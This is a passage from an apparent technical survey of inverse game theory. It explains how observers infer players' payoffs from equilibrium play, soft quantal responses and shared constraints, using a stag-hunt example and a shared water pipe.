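When d is positive, this changes sign at q = 3/4, as it does under the true payoffs, so hunter 1's best responses are the same. The observer still can't determine the size of d or any amount that depends only on hunter 2's action. Even this set includes d = 0, where hunter 1 is indifferent between its actions.

The observer doesn't have the list of equilibria. The players typically show only one, and finding the others would require the true rewards, which the observer is trying to infer. Even with the rewards, computing the equilibria of a general-sum Markov game would be intractable. Freihaut and Ramponi accept that their definition doesn't solve this problem.

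Records from several groups could narrow the set of possible rewards. If a second village has the same payoffs but its hunters have settled on hare, the observer can combine the inequalities from both villages. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do something similar for single agents, using several imperfect demonstrators. Each has a stated level of suboptimality, which gives a linear constraint on the rewards. They prove that the joint feasible set never grows as demonstrators are added, and they characterise exactly when a new one shrinks it. In the hunters' case, another village that always hunts stag would add nothing, while one that hunts hare would rule out both alternative games. However, it is hard to know whether the villages have the same payoffs.

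### Learning the set from recorded actions

So far the observer has known the players' strategies. Barbara and colleagues study the case where it has only a record of their actions, with no payoffs. Two players, each with n actions, repeatedly play a one-shot game, choosing independently and using the same strategies every time. All payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The goal is to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a set of payoff tables within Hausdorff distance ε of the feasible set.

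For exact equilibria, this is impossible in general. Their proof uses two cases with two actions each. Translated to the hunters, hunter 2 always hunts stag. In the first case hunter 1 does too, and in the second it takes a hare with a small probability π. The conditions on hunter 1's payoffs are then:

- u₁(stag, stag) ≥ u₁(hare, stag) if it never takes a hare;
- u₁(stag, stag) = u₁(hare, stag) if it ever does.

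This is the abrupt change that motivated a tolerance earlier. A table with 1 for a joint stag hunt and −1 for switching to hare satisfies the inequality. The equation requires the two entries to be equal, and the closest choice is 0 for both, which moves each entry by 1. So the two sets are at least 1 apart, however rarely hunter 1 takes a hare.

The two records, on the other hand, become almost impossible to tell apart. If hunter 1 takes a hare one morning in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 mornings go by without one. Barbara and colleagues show that the observer needs an expected number of observations of at least

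log(1/(4δ)) / log(1/(1 − π)).

With δ = 0.05, this is about 160 mornings if π is 0.01, about 1,600 if π is 0.001, and about 16,000 if π is 0.0001. Since π can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of mornings is enough for every π, and someone watching a hunter who never takes a hare can never be confident enough to stop. The result also holds for zero-sum games.

One way out is to assume that players use each of their actions either never or with probability at least π_min. Any method then needs a number of observations of at least the order of

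log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The first term is the number of samples needed to find out which actions the players ever use, and the second is the number needed to measure how often they use them. The second term grows with 1/ε² for the same reason that telling a fair coin from one with a bias of ε takes about 1/ε² tosses.

A simple method achieves this rate, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The observer counts how often each player uses each action, treats the frequencies as the true strategies, and returns every payoff table that makes them an equilibrium. To prove that this works, Barbara and colleagues take a table from the true set and adjust it until it fits the frequencies. Once the observer has identified which actions the players use, no entry in player 1's table has to change by more than four times the total error in player 2's frequencies. If hunter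 2 hunts stag with probability 0.75 and the observer estimates 0.76, the errors for stag and hare add up to 0.02, so hunter 1's payoffs have to change by at most 0.08. Errors in hunter 1's frequencies don't matter here, because an exact equilibrium only requires the actions hunter 1 uses to earn the same against hunter 2.

The other way out is a tolerance. Let g be the amount by which hunter 1 prefers stag to hare when hunter 2 hunts stag. It can't be more than 2 or less than −2. If hunter 1 never takes a hare, the observed play is an α-Nash equilibrium for hunter 1 when g ≥ −α. If it takes a hare with probability π, the condition becomes

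−α/(1 − π) ≤ g ≤ α/π.

The upper limit appears because a hunter who loses g on a fraction π of mornings loses πg on average. When π is below α/2, the limit is above 2 and rules nothing out, so very rare hares no longer matter and the abrupt change disappears.

Actions with a probability close to α/2 are still hard to deal with, because a small error in their estimated frequency shifts the limit on g. With α = 0.02 and ε = 0.005, for instance, the observer has to distinguish a hunter who takes a hare on 1% of mornings from one who does so on 1.015%, which takes on the order of a million mornings. In general, the number of observations needed grows with 1/(ε²α).

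| Assumption about play | Observations needed, up to constants and logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | No finite number is always enough |
| Exact equilibrium, with every used action at probability π_min or more | log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| α-Nash equilibrium | (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α) |

The same counting method works with a tolerance. Its guarantee includes an extra term of √n log(1/δ)/(εα), which comes from actions that never appear in the record. Barbara and colleagues' upper and lower bounds match when ε is at most about 1/√n.

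An observer can use a tolerance α even if it believes that play is an exact equilibrium, since the true payoffs also belong to the looser set. A larger α makes that set easier to learn but less informative. At α = 2 the set contains every payoff table, because no player can gain more than 2 by deviating.

Freihaut and Ramponi avoid the problem of rare actions in a different way, by assuming that every player uses just one action in each state. A single look at each state then reveals the whole policy. What remains is to estimate the transition probabilities, and for this they assume a simulator that can try any joint action in any state. Their method samples all of these equally and needs a number of samples of the order of

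γ² R²_max |S| |A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

where R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of joint actions. Here ε is a Nash gap instead of a distance between payoff tables. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by more than 10,000, and each extra player with two actions doubles it. The assumption of one action per state matters a great deal, because a player who mixes even slightly brings back the difficulty that Barbara and colleagues identified.

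### Choosing one reward from the set

Many applications need a single reward. Researchers can choose one in several ways, each of which adds an assumption that the record of play doesn't contain.

The most common way to narrow the set of possible rewards is to restrict payoffs to a parametric family. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) assumes that each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the joint action, such as risk or comfort, and infers only the weights. This greatly reduces the number of unknowns, but the method can't assign weight to a feature that was left out. Setting all weights to zero also still gives the all-zero reward, under which any play is an equilibrium, so the observer has to fix a scale or the value of some payoff as well.

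The choice of reward family can also build in a conclusion about the players. Suppose an observer assumes that a hunter's payoff is the sum of one number for its own action and another for its partner's. The difference between the payoffs for stag and hare is then the same whatever the partner does. After seeing both players hunt stag, the observer would wrongly conclude that stag is also at least as good as hare against a hare hunter, although the observed play doesn't constrain those payoffs. In the true game, stag gives 0 against a hare hunter and hare gives 3.

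When no rewards in the family make the observed play an exact equilibrium, the observer must choose the rewards that fit best. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) adds up what each player could have gained by deviating alone, averages this total over the record, and selects the parameters with the lowest average. In tests on firms competing over quantities in a network of markets, the method was substantially more robust to noise than existing ones.

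The choice of measure can matter as much as the data. In the earlier case, hunter 1 hunts stag alone day after day while hunter 2 takes a hare, and only the worth x of a hare is unknown. For any x between 0 and 4, hunter 1 could gain x by switching and hunter 2 could gain 4 − x. Minimising the larger gain gives x = 2, but minimising the total gain doesn't favour any of these values, because the total is always 4.

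The maximum entropy principle applies here to behaviour instead of payoffs. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. *Computational Rationalization* considers predictions of joint behaviour that satisfy its constraints on regret, which is what players could have gained by acting differently. It selects the prediction with the highest entropy to avoid assuming any pattern beyond what the constraints require. This is a cautious default for an observer with little data, though real players may well have conventions that make their behaviour much more regular.

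Other rules select a point well inside the feasible set. Cui, Yu and colleagues, in *Inverse Game Theory* (2025), choose the incenter, the point furthest from the nearest boundary, so a small change in the data is less likely to make the chosen payoffs infeasible. Their method can include prior knowledge about utilities and handle play that isn't an exact equilibrium, and it outperformed earlier methods in three applications. Chen, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, in *PIE*, approximate the centroid, the average of all the points in the set. They also replace equilibrium with simpler assumptions, such as that each player best responds to the others' most recent actions.

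We can compare these rules on the joint stag hunt. Suppose the observer knows that hunting stag alone is worth 0, that a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, and that neither a hare nor a share in a stag has negative value. The observer doesn't know either value, and the record shows only that a hare is worth no more than a share in a stag. Payoffs have no natural scale, so after choosing a reward with each rule, we can rescale it to make a share in the stag worth 4.

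| Rule | Inferred worth of a hare |
|---|---|
| Largest margin between stag and hare | 0 |
| Incenter, measuring distance by angle | 1.7 |
| Centroid | 2 |
| True value | 3 |

With the worth of a shared stag on the horizontal axis and that of a hare on the vertical axis, the feasible values form a wedge between 0° and 45°. The incenter is the wedge's middle line, at 22.5°, where a hare is worth 0.41 times as much as the stag. Natarajan and colleagues used the largest margin as their criterion.

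All of these rules underestimate the hare's value, because the true value is close to the boundary at 4, where the hunters would be indifferent. Staying away from the boundary amounts to assuming that players clearly prefer what they do. If hares became worth 2 more, every rule in the table would predict that a joint stag hunt remains an equilibrium, but under the true payoffs it would not.

For some questions, the observer can use the whole set without choosing one value from it. If hares became worth less, a joint stag hunt would remain an equilibrium for every value in the set. If hares became worth 2 more, it would remain an equilibrium only for values up to 2, so the observer would know that the record isn't enough to tell whether it would.

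## What changes if players respond softly rather than exactly?

In a Nash equilibrium, no player ever chooses an action that earns less than another, even if the difference is tiny. Real people do choose worse actions, but less often when they would lose more by it. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined an equilibrium with this pattern. In their quantal response equilibrium, or soft equilibrium, each player chooses worse actions less often, judging them by how the others actually play, mistakes included.

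The most common version is the logit form. Let ūᵢ(aᵢ) be the payoff that player i expects from action aᵢ, given the others' strategies. Then

πᵢ(aᵢ) = exp(λūᵢ(aᵢ)) / Σ exp(λūᵢ(aᵢ′)), summing over all of player i's actions aᵢ′.

The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the player favours better actions. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the player's behaviour approaches a best response. A profile is a soft equilibrium if the equation holds for every player. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a soft equilibrium always exists, and that in the logit form soft equilibria approach Nash equilibria as λ grows.

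If both hunters hunt stag with probability p, stag earns 4p and hare earns 3, so the condition is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4p − 3))).

At λ = 1 the solution is p ≈ 0.06. Against a partner who hunts stag 6% of the time, stag earns 0.24, which is 2.76 less than hare earns. Each hunter therefore chooses stag exp(−2.76) ≈ 0.06 times as often as hare.

Soft equilibrium often fits experiments better than Nash equilibrium. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) discusses a game where two players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, one gets 6 and the other gets 2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the less rewarding action 25% of the time. The soft equilibrium at λ = 0.4 raises this to about 40%, and subjects in the experiment chose it 37% of the time.

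### Randomness as noise or as preference

One way to derive the logit form is to add a random error to each expected payoff and have the player choose the action with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the choice probabilities are exactly those above. A larger λ means smaller errors. The errors could be miscalculations, or real parts of the player's payoff that the observer's model leaves out.

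The other way is to suppose that players like randomness. A soft player behaves as if it were maximising

uᵢ(π) + H(πᵢ)/λ,

where H(πᵢ) = −Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) ln πᵢ(aᵢ) is the entropy of its strategy. Adding such a term is called entropy regularization, and a soft equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with these modified payoffs. At λ = 1, each hunter gives up 0.16 in payoff compared with always hunting hare, but gains 0.23 in entropy.

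This second reading gives a simple bound on the Nash gap. A deviation can't increase the sum of the player's payoff and entropy term, and the entropy of the deviation is never negative. So a deviation can raise the payoff by at most the current entropy term, which is no more than (ln m)/λ for a player with m actions. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) uses a result of this kind to treat soft equilibria as ε-Nash equilibria of the original game. For the hunters at λ = 1, the bound is 0.69, while the actual gap is 0.06 × 2.76 ≈ 0.16.

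In a Markov game, each policy is a Boltzmann distribution, meaning one with probabilities proportional to the exponential of some score. The score here is the Q-value averaged over the others' actions:

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ exp(λ Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)).

Because the Q-values include the entropy terms from later steps, a soft player values having options. A state with two equally good actions is worth (ln 2)/λ more to it than a state with only one of them. The bound on the Nash gap grows to (ln m)/(λ(1 − γ)) because the entropy terms add up over time. If the hunters meet every day with γ = 0.9, the bound at λ = 1 is 6.9 and the actual gap is 1.64.

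### Reading payoffs from frequencies

Soft play is useful to an observer because the frequencies of worse actions show how much worse they are. Taking logarithms of the logit formula for two actions gives

ln(πᵢ(aᵢ) / πᵢ(aᵢ′)) = λ(ūᵢ(aᵢ) − ūᵢ(aᵢ′)).

The left side is the log-odds of the two actions. With soft responses, every pair of actions gives the observer an equation, whereas exact equilibrium mostly gave inequalities.

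Suppose the observer knows that λ = 1 and knows every payoff except the worth x of a hare. If each hunter hunts stag 6% of the time, the log-odds of hunting stag are −2.76. These equal the difference in expected payoff between stag and hare, 0.24 − x, so x = 3, the true value. An observer who assumed exact equilibrium would infer from the same data that the hunters are indifferent and that a hare is worth 0.24.

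The picture is less clear when more payoffs are unknown. Let d be the amount by which hunter 1 prefers stag to hare when the partner hunts stag, and e the same amount when the partner hunts hare. The true values are 1 and −3. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the log-odds of stag are

λ(qd + (1 − q)e).

At λ = 1 and q ≈ 0.06, this gives 0.06d + 0.94e = −2.76, one equation in two unknowns. The equation constrains e tightly because the partner nearly always hunts hare. If d is between −4 and 4, e must be between −3.2 and −2.7. But the observer can't tell whether d is positive. Setting both d and e to −2.76 fits perfectly, and in that game a hunter should always hunt hare.

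Observing hunter 1 with a second partner can identify both d and e. If that partner goes for stag 90% of the time, hunter 1's log-odds of choosing stag rise to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, a probability of about 65%. The log-odds are linear in q, with slope d − e and intercept e, so two points determine both values. The slope is (0.6 + 2.76)/(0.9 − 0.06) = 4 and the intercept is 0.6 − 4 × 0.9 = −3, which gives d = 1 and e = −3.

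This works well only if the two partners behave quite differently. If the second partner had hunted stag 7% of the time, an error of 0.02 in one of the log-odds would have changed the estimated slope by nearly 2. If the partner has n actions, each comparison between two of hunter 1's actions involves n payoff differences, so the observer needs n partners whose strategies are linearly independent.

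Even then, as under exact equilibrium, the observer can't identify any part of a player's reward that depends only on the partner's action. If hunter 1's reward were 4 higher whenever the partner hunts hare, a joint hare hunt would be worth 7 to hunter 1 and a joint stag hunt still 4, but hunter 1 would behave exactly as before. So the observer can't tell whether the hunters would rather both hunt stag or both hunt hare.

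### Averaged rewards in Markov games

Freihaut and Ramponi extend this reasoning to Markov games. With two players, the policies determine player 1's rewards only through the equation

Σ π₂(b | s) R₁(s, a, b) = (1/λ) ln π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ Σ π₂(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b) V₁(s′),

where the first sum runs over player 2's actions b and the last over both b and the next state s′. V₁ can be any function of the state, which is the same uncertainty about the timing of rewards that arises under exact equilibrium. The left side is an average over player 2's actions. In a game with five players and two actions each, a player has 32 rewards in each state, but the observer gets equations for only two averages.

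Even the averages are uncertain as long as V₁ is free. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the observer can recover them up to a constant by watching player 1 respond to two opponents who cause different transitions, provided that a matrix built from those transitions has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Their theorem also assumes that player 1's averaged rewards are the same against both opponents. That assumption fails for the hunters, since the average reward from stag is 0.24 against the first partner and 3.6 against the second. The theorem is better suited to games where opponents affect the next state but not a player's immediate reward.

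Full rewards are easier to identify if they are linearly separable, meaning that R₁(s, a, b) is the sum of a term for player 1's action and a term for player 2's. Averaging over player 2's actions then leaves the differences in reward between player 1's actions unchanged. If the observer sees two environments with the same rewards, the same opponent policy and sufficiently different transitions, it can identify the reward for player 1's own actions up to a constant.

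This is the additive form of payoffs that misled the observer of the joint stag hunt earlier, and it causes the same problem here. It forces d and e to be equal, so an observer would set both to −2.76. The observer would then predict that hunter 1 goes for stag 6% of the time even with a partner who always hunts stag, when the true figure is 73%.

Freihaut and Ramponi also found that, in simple games, rewards inferred from soft play introduced no new pure equilibria and correlated more strongly with the true rewards than those inferred from exact play. The hunters' equation shows why new equilibria are unlikely. For one hunter on stag and one on hare to be an equilibrium, the stag hunter would need e ≥ 0, which requires d ≤ −46, and a reasonable bound on payoffs rules that out. But soft play can still lead the observer to miss a true equilibrium. With d = −2.76, for example, the joint stag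 hunt is no longer an equilibrium.

Learning rewards from soft play also takes a lot of data, because the log of a small probability is hard to estimate. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples is 1/Δ⁴ times the bound for exact play with one action per state, where Δ is a lower bound on the probability of every action. For the hunters at λ = 1, this factor is about 80,000. It grows quickly as players become more rational, because they make fewer of the mistakes the method learns from.

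### Linear rewards in zero-sum games

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, get stronger results by restricting both the game and the form of the rewards. Their games have two players and are zero-sum, so there is only one payoff table to infer. They assume each entry is a weighted sum of k known features of the joint action, so only the weights are unknown.

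If the players have m and n actions, comparing each action with the player's first one gives m − 1 equations for one player and n − 1 for the other. All m + n − 2 equations are linear in the k weights. Liao and colleagues prove that a unique solution exists exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank k, which requires k ≤ m + n − 2. If each player has ten actions, the observer can identify at most 18 weights, although the payoff table has 100 entries.

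The zero-sum assumption matters here because both players' choices carry information about the same table. In a general-sum game with separate weights for each player, a player's weights can be inferred only from that player's own log-odds. Each hunter provides one equation, which was enough to find the worth of a hare but would not be enough to find both d and e.

Liao and colleagues estimate the weights by counting how often each player uses each action and then fitting the equations by least squares. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. If the rank condition fails, they return a confidence set that contains all the weights consistent with the equations, and this set approaches the true set at the same rate. They extend the approach to Markov games under similar linear assumptions. In both cases the observer must know λ.

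### Rational players or high stakes?

The logit formula contains only the product of λ and the payoffs. Doubling every payoff and halving λ leaves behaviour unchanged, so an observer can't distinguish careful players in a low-stakes game from careless ones in a high-stakes game. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this problem in the zero-sum setting of Liao and colleagues, using the temperature, 1/λ, in place of λ.

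They also assume that the observer knows the length of the vector of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Their method estimates the ratio of the weights to the temperature by least squares, then uses the known length to separate the two. They prove that this identifies both the weights and the temperature if and only if the rank condition holds and the players don't choose all actions equally often. If the players do choose all actions equally often, the data are consistent with equal payoffs at any temperature.

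The length is often unknown in practice. If the observer assumes twice the true length, the estimated temperature also doubles, but the relative sizes of the weights are still correct. In simulations with 20 actions per player, Virk and colleagues varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and the error in the weights' direction stayed low. The method is therefore useful for estimating how much players care about one thing relative to another, but it gives no independent measure of their rationality, because the estimate of λ depends on the assumed length.

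A wrong λ does more damage when the observer already knows some of the payoffs. Suppose the observer knows that a share in a stag is worth 4 and sees the hunters choose stag 6% of the time, as before. The inferred worth of a hare is then

x = 0.24 + 2.76/λ.

An observer who assumes λ = 2 estimates the value at 1.62, when it is actually 3. One who assumes λ = 0.5 estimates it at 5.76, which is more than a share in a stag and would make hunting hare the best choice whatever the partner did. The error no longer just rescales the payoffs, because the worth of the stag is fixed.

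Using two partners to identify d and e also requires the hunter's λ to be the same with both. Goeree and colleagues caution that there is no prior reason to expect a λ value that predicts one experiment well to do so in another with different subjects and payment rules.

### One soft equilibrium or several?

Regularization doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium in general-sum games, as the example of the hunters shows. Researchers nevertheless often present it as a way to avoid the problem of multiple equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi, for example, say that entropy-regularized Markov games have a unique equilibrium.

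| λ | Probability of stag | Nash gap | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 2.84 |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.00002 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 3.86 |

These are all the soft equilibria at the two values of λ. Both hunters must hunt stag with the same probability, because the one who hunted it more often would need a partner who hunted it more often still. Two new equilibria appear at λ ≈ 3.59, near p = 0.92, and as λ grows, one moves towards the joint stag hunt and the other towards the mixed Nash equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues describe the same pattern in a game where two players choose between high and low effort, and the high-effort equilibrium disappears when there is enough noise.

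Regularization can even create several equilibria in a game that has only one. Harris, McCallum and Harre, in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, find this in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose defecting gains a player 10 if the other cooperates and 0.1 if the other defects. At λ = 1, both players cooperate with probability 0.16 in one soft equilibrium. In two others, one player cooperates with probability 0.45 and the other with probability 0.01. The first player faces almost certain defection, so it gains little by defecting and chooses almost at random. Because the first player often cooperates, the second gains a lot by defecting and nearly always does.

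The equations for inferring payoffs don't require a unique equilibrium, since they hold at every soft equilibrium. Having several equilibria becomes a problem when someone uses the inferred rewards to predict or produce behaviour. Suppose the observer learns from hunters who hunt stag 97% of the time and recovers the payoffs and λ = 4 perfectly. A learner that solves the resulting game may still settle on the hare equilibrium and earn 3.00 instead of 3.86.

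McKelvey and Palfrey select an equilibrium by following the soft equilibrium continuously from λ = 0, which leads to a single Nash equilibrium in almost all games. For the hunters, that equilibrium is the one where both choose hare. At λ = 0 each hunter chooses stag half the time, so stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, and raising λ makes hare more likely. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which equilibrium this procedure selects in two-player, two-action coordination games. A learner could also use a λ low enough to guarantee a unique equilibrium, but the hunters would then choose stag less than half the time, so the model couldn't reproduce the demonstrators' behavior.

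Several conditions do guarantee a unique soft equilibrium:

- **Zero-sum games.** The results of Liao and colleagues and of Virk and colleagues are safe for this reason. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) notes that uniqueness also holds for one-shot games with more players if they interact in pairs on a network and all the payoffs add up to zero.
- **Opposed incentives in games with two actions each.** If one player favours an action more when the other uses it more, while the second player's incentive runs the opposite way, their response curves slope in opposite directions and cross once. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) proves a result of this type for any levels of noise.
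- **A condition on costs.** Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, arrange all the players' costs in one matrix C and require C + Cᵀ to be positive semidefinite, which means that no vector z makes zᵀ(C + Cᵀ)z negative.
- **Enough noise.** If each player's choice probabilities change less than the other's do, the two responses can meet at only one point. For the hunters, λ < 1 guarantees this.

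Yu and colleagues present their condition as covering general-sum games, but an ordinary matrix game can satisfy it only if every pairwise interaction is zero-sum. In such a game, the cost of a player's action doesn't depend on how often that player uses it, so the diagonal blocks of C are zero. The matrix C + Cᵀ can then be positive semidefinite only if its other blocks are zero too. The condition covers other games only when players' costs also depend on their own mixtures.

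The noise condition covers games with mixed interests. *DICE* (2026) proves uniqueness by comparing how strongly players' incentives are coupled to the weight on entropy. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) takes a similar approach with players who are also risk-averse, and shows that strong enough regularization is sufficient under its assumptions. These conditions can be stricter than necessary. For example, the hunters have a unique soft equilibrium up to λ ≈ 3.59, well above the guaranteed range.

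### How much does soft response rule out?

The results on identification rely on the logit form, and economists have debated how much quantal response restricts behaviour without it. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the general theory can explain any behaviour in any one-shot game, as long as every action has positive probability. The result holds even if the errors in a player's payoffs must be independent of each other or must all have the same distribution. It fails only when the theory imposes both requirements or something similar.

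Suppose both hunters hunt stag 60% of the time. Stag then earns 2.4 and hare earns 3, so no value of λ can explain why they choose stag more often than hare. But suppose each hunter's payoff from stag has an error of +1 with probability 0.6 and −1.5 with probability 0.4, which averages to zero, while hare has no error. Stag then looks better than hare (3.4 against 3) 60% of the time, so the behaviour is a quantal response equilibrium.

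The same flexibility means that an observer who doesn't know the payoffs may learn nothing about them from the data of a single game. Haile and colleagues point out that this is worse than failing to find a unique answer, because the data then don't rule out any payoffs.

Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers almost always assume independent and identically distributed errors, and that this assumption does restrict the behaviour the model allows. With two actions, a player must then choose the better one more than half the time. For the hunters, this excludes any stag probability between 0.5 and 0.75, whatever distribution the errors follow. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction is weak in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it allows any rate of cooperation below one half.

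How much the observer learns about x, the worth of a hare, therefore depends heavily on the assumptions. In each case below, both hunters choose stag 6% of the time and the observer knows the other payoffs.

| Assumption about the hunters | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|
| Exact Nash equilibrium | x = 0.24 |
| Logit response with λ = 1 | x = 3 |
| Logit response with unknown λ | x > 0.24 |
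| Any independent, identically distributed errors | x > 0.24 |
| Independent errors whose distributions may differ | Nothing |

Haile and colleagues suggest testing quantal response by comparing behaviour across related games while limiting how the errors may change between them. For example, if the error distribution stays the same and only one action's expected payoff rises, players must choose that action more often. The paper reviews mixed evidence on whether the distribution does stay the same. One study explained behaviour across several versions of a game with a single distribution, but another formally tested that assumption and rejected it. Others found that the best-fitting distribution changed with the size of the payoffs or as players gained experience.

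## What changes if players share constraints?

So far, each player could choose any of its strategies whatever the others did. Two cars crossing at a junction don't have this freedom, because they can't occupy the same spot at once. Neither do two households on one water pipe, because together they can't draw more than the pipe carries.

A generalized Nash equilibrium is a profile that respects every constraint and in which no player can gain by switching alone to another choice that the constraints permit. If Xᵢ(x₋ᵢ) is the set of choices open to player i when the others choose x₋ᵢ, the condition is

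uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every xᵢ′ in Xᵢ(x₋ᵢ).

The idea comes from economics, though Facchinei and Kanzow (2007) note in a survey that many other fields now use it.

Suppose a hare is worth 5 and a warden allows the two hunters only one hare a day between them. Hunter 1 hunts stag alone and gets 0, while hunter 2 takes the hare. Hunter 1 would rather have a hare, but the quota is full. Hunter 2 would drop from 5 to 4 by joining the stag hunt. So this is a generalized Nash equilibrium, although it wouldn't be a Nash equilibrium without the quota. An observer who didn't know about the quota would infer that hunter 1 likes hunting stag alone at least as much as taking a hare, but one who knew about it would learn nothing about hunter 1's payoffs, because hunter 1 had no other option.

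### Two users of one pipe

Two users draw amounts x₁ and x₂ from a pipe that can supply at most 1 in total, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. User i earns aᵢxᵢ − xᵢ²/2, so its marginal value of water is aᵢ − xᵢ. Without the limit, it would draw aᵢ.

If a₁ = a₂ = 2, each user wants twice what the pipe can carry and takes whatever the other leaves, so every split that uses the full capacity is an equilibrium, including those where one user gets everything. An even split earns each user 0.875, while a split of 0.9 and 0.1 earns them 1.395 and 0.195. Neither user's payoff depends on the other's draw, so the shared limit alone creates all these equilibria. *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) notes that shared constraints usually lead to multiple equilibria even in convex games, which are normally the easy case.

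Now suppose an observer knows the limit and the form of the payoffs, but not a₁ or a₂, and sees each user draw 0.5. Any aᵢ of at least 0.5 fits, so the observer can't tell how much more each user wanted. A user with a lower aᵢ would have drawn less, but the limit would have kept a user with a higher aᵢ from drawing more.

### Putting a price on the limit

A Lagrange multiplier measures how much a constraint costs a player. For user i, the multiplier μᵢ is the rate at which its payoff would rise if it could use a little more capacity. The user behaves as if it paid a price of μᵢ per unit of water. When both users draw something, the following conditions hold at an equilibrium:

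- aᵢ − xᵢ = μᵢ, so a little more water is worth exactly its price (stationarity);
- x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so the users respect the limit (feasibility);
- μᵢ ≥ 0, so the price is never negative;
- μᵢ(1 − x₁ − x₂) = 0, so the price is zero if any capacity is left over (complementary slackness).

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. They are first-order conditions, which means that they use only the slopes of the payoffs.

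If the users draw 0.3 and 0.5, the pipe has capacity left over, so both multipliers are zero and the observer can read off a₁ = 0.3 and a₂ = 0.5. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) uses the same fact for a single agent. Removing the multipliers of inactive constraints often leaves few enough unknowns for a unique answer. When the pipe is full, the observer has two equations, aᵢ = xᵢ + μᵢ, and four unknowns, a₁, a₂, μ₁ and μ₂.

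In general, each player has its own multiplier for a shared constraint, as in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025). Many methods assume these multipliers are equal, which gives a variational equilibrium. For the two users, equal multipliers add the equation a₁ − x₁ = a₂ − x₂.

| Observed draws | Separate multipliers | Common multiplier |
|---|---|---|
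| 0.3 and 0.5 | a₁ = 0.3, a₂ = 0.5 | a₁ = 0.3, a₂ = 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | a₁ ≥ 0.5, a₂ ≥ 0.5 | a₁ = a₂ ≥ 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | a₁ ≥ 0.9, a₂ ≥ 0.1 | a₁ = a₂ + 0.8, a₂ ≥ 0.1 |

A common multiplier also helps with prediction. If a₁ = a₂ = 2, the even split is the only equilibrium with a common multiplier, μ = 1.5.

Assuming a common multiplier makes sense when there is a market for the scarce resource. *First-Order Algorithms for Nonlinear Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2022) traces the assumption to economic models where the multipliers are resource prices, and *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) interprets the common multiplier as the uniform price in an auction. If a water company charged both users the same price per unit, each would buy water until an additional unit was worth exactly that price to them.

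*Peer-to-Peer Electricity Market Analysis* (2018) points out that the multipliers can differ when there is no market. Suppose a₁ = a₂ = 2, but user 1 is upstream and takes 0.9 before the water reaches user 2. The true multipliers are 1.1 and 1.9. An observer who assumes they are equal will infer that user 1 values water more, when user 1 took more only because it was upstream.

Equal multipliers also require payoffs in comparable units. Multiplying user 1's payoff by ten doesn't change its behaviour, but it multiplies μ₁ by ten. Rosen's normalized equilibria are more flexible because they only fix the ratio between the players' multipliers, but the observer then has to know that ratio. Players can also settle on an equilibrium in other ways, as in *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026), where they agree beforehand on a selection rule such as Nash bargaining.

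### Minimizing the residual

One way to infer payoffs is to put the observed behaviour into the KKT conditions and search for the payoffs and multipliers that violate them least. The total violation is the residual. For one observation of the pipe with a common multiplier μ, it could be

|a₁ − x₁ − μ| + |a₂ − x₂ − μ| + |μ(1 − x₁ − x₂)|.

Because x₁ and x₂ are data, everything inside the absolute values is linear in the unknowns. The observer can therefore minimize the residual with a linear program, without computing an equilibrium.

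*Using Inverse Optimization to Learn Cost Functions in Generalized Nash Games* (Allen, Dickerson and Gabriel, 2021) shows that the residual method extends to shared constraints if the players' multipliers are equal. In the paper's traffic example, each player sends one unit of flow across a road network and can divide it among several routes. Each road has a base cost, a congestion cost that grows with total traffic, and a capacity that all the players share.

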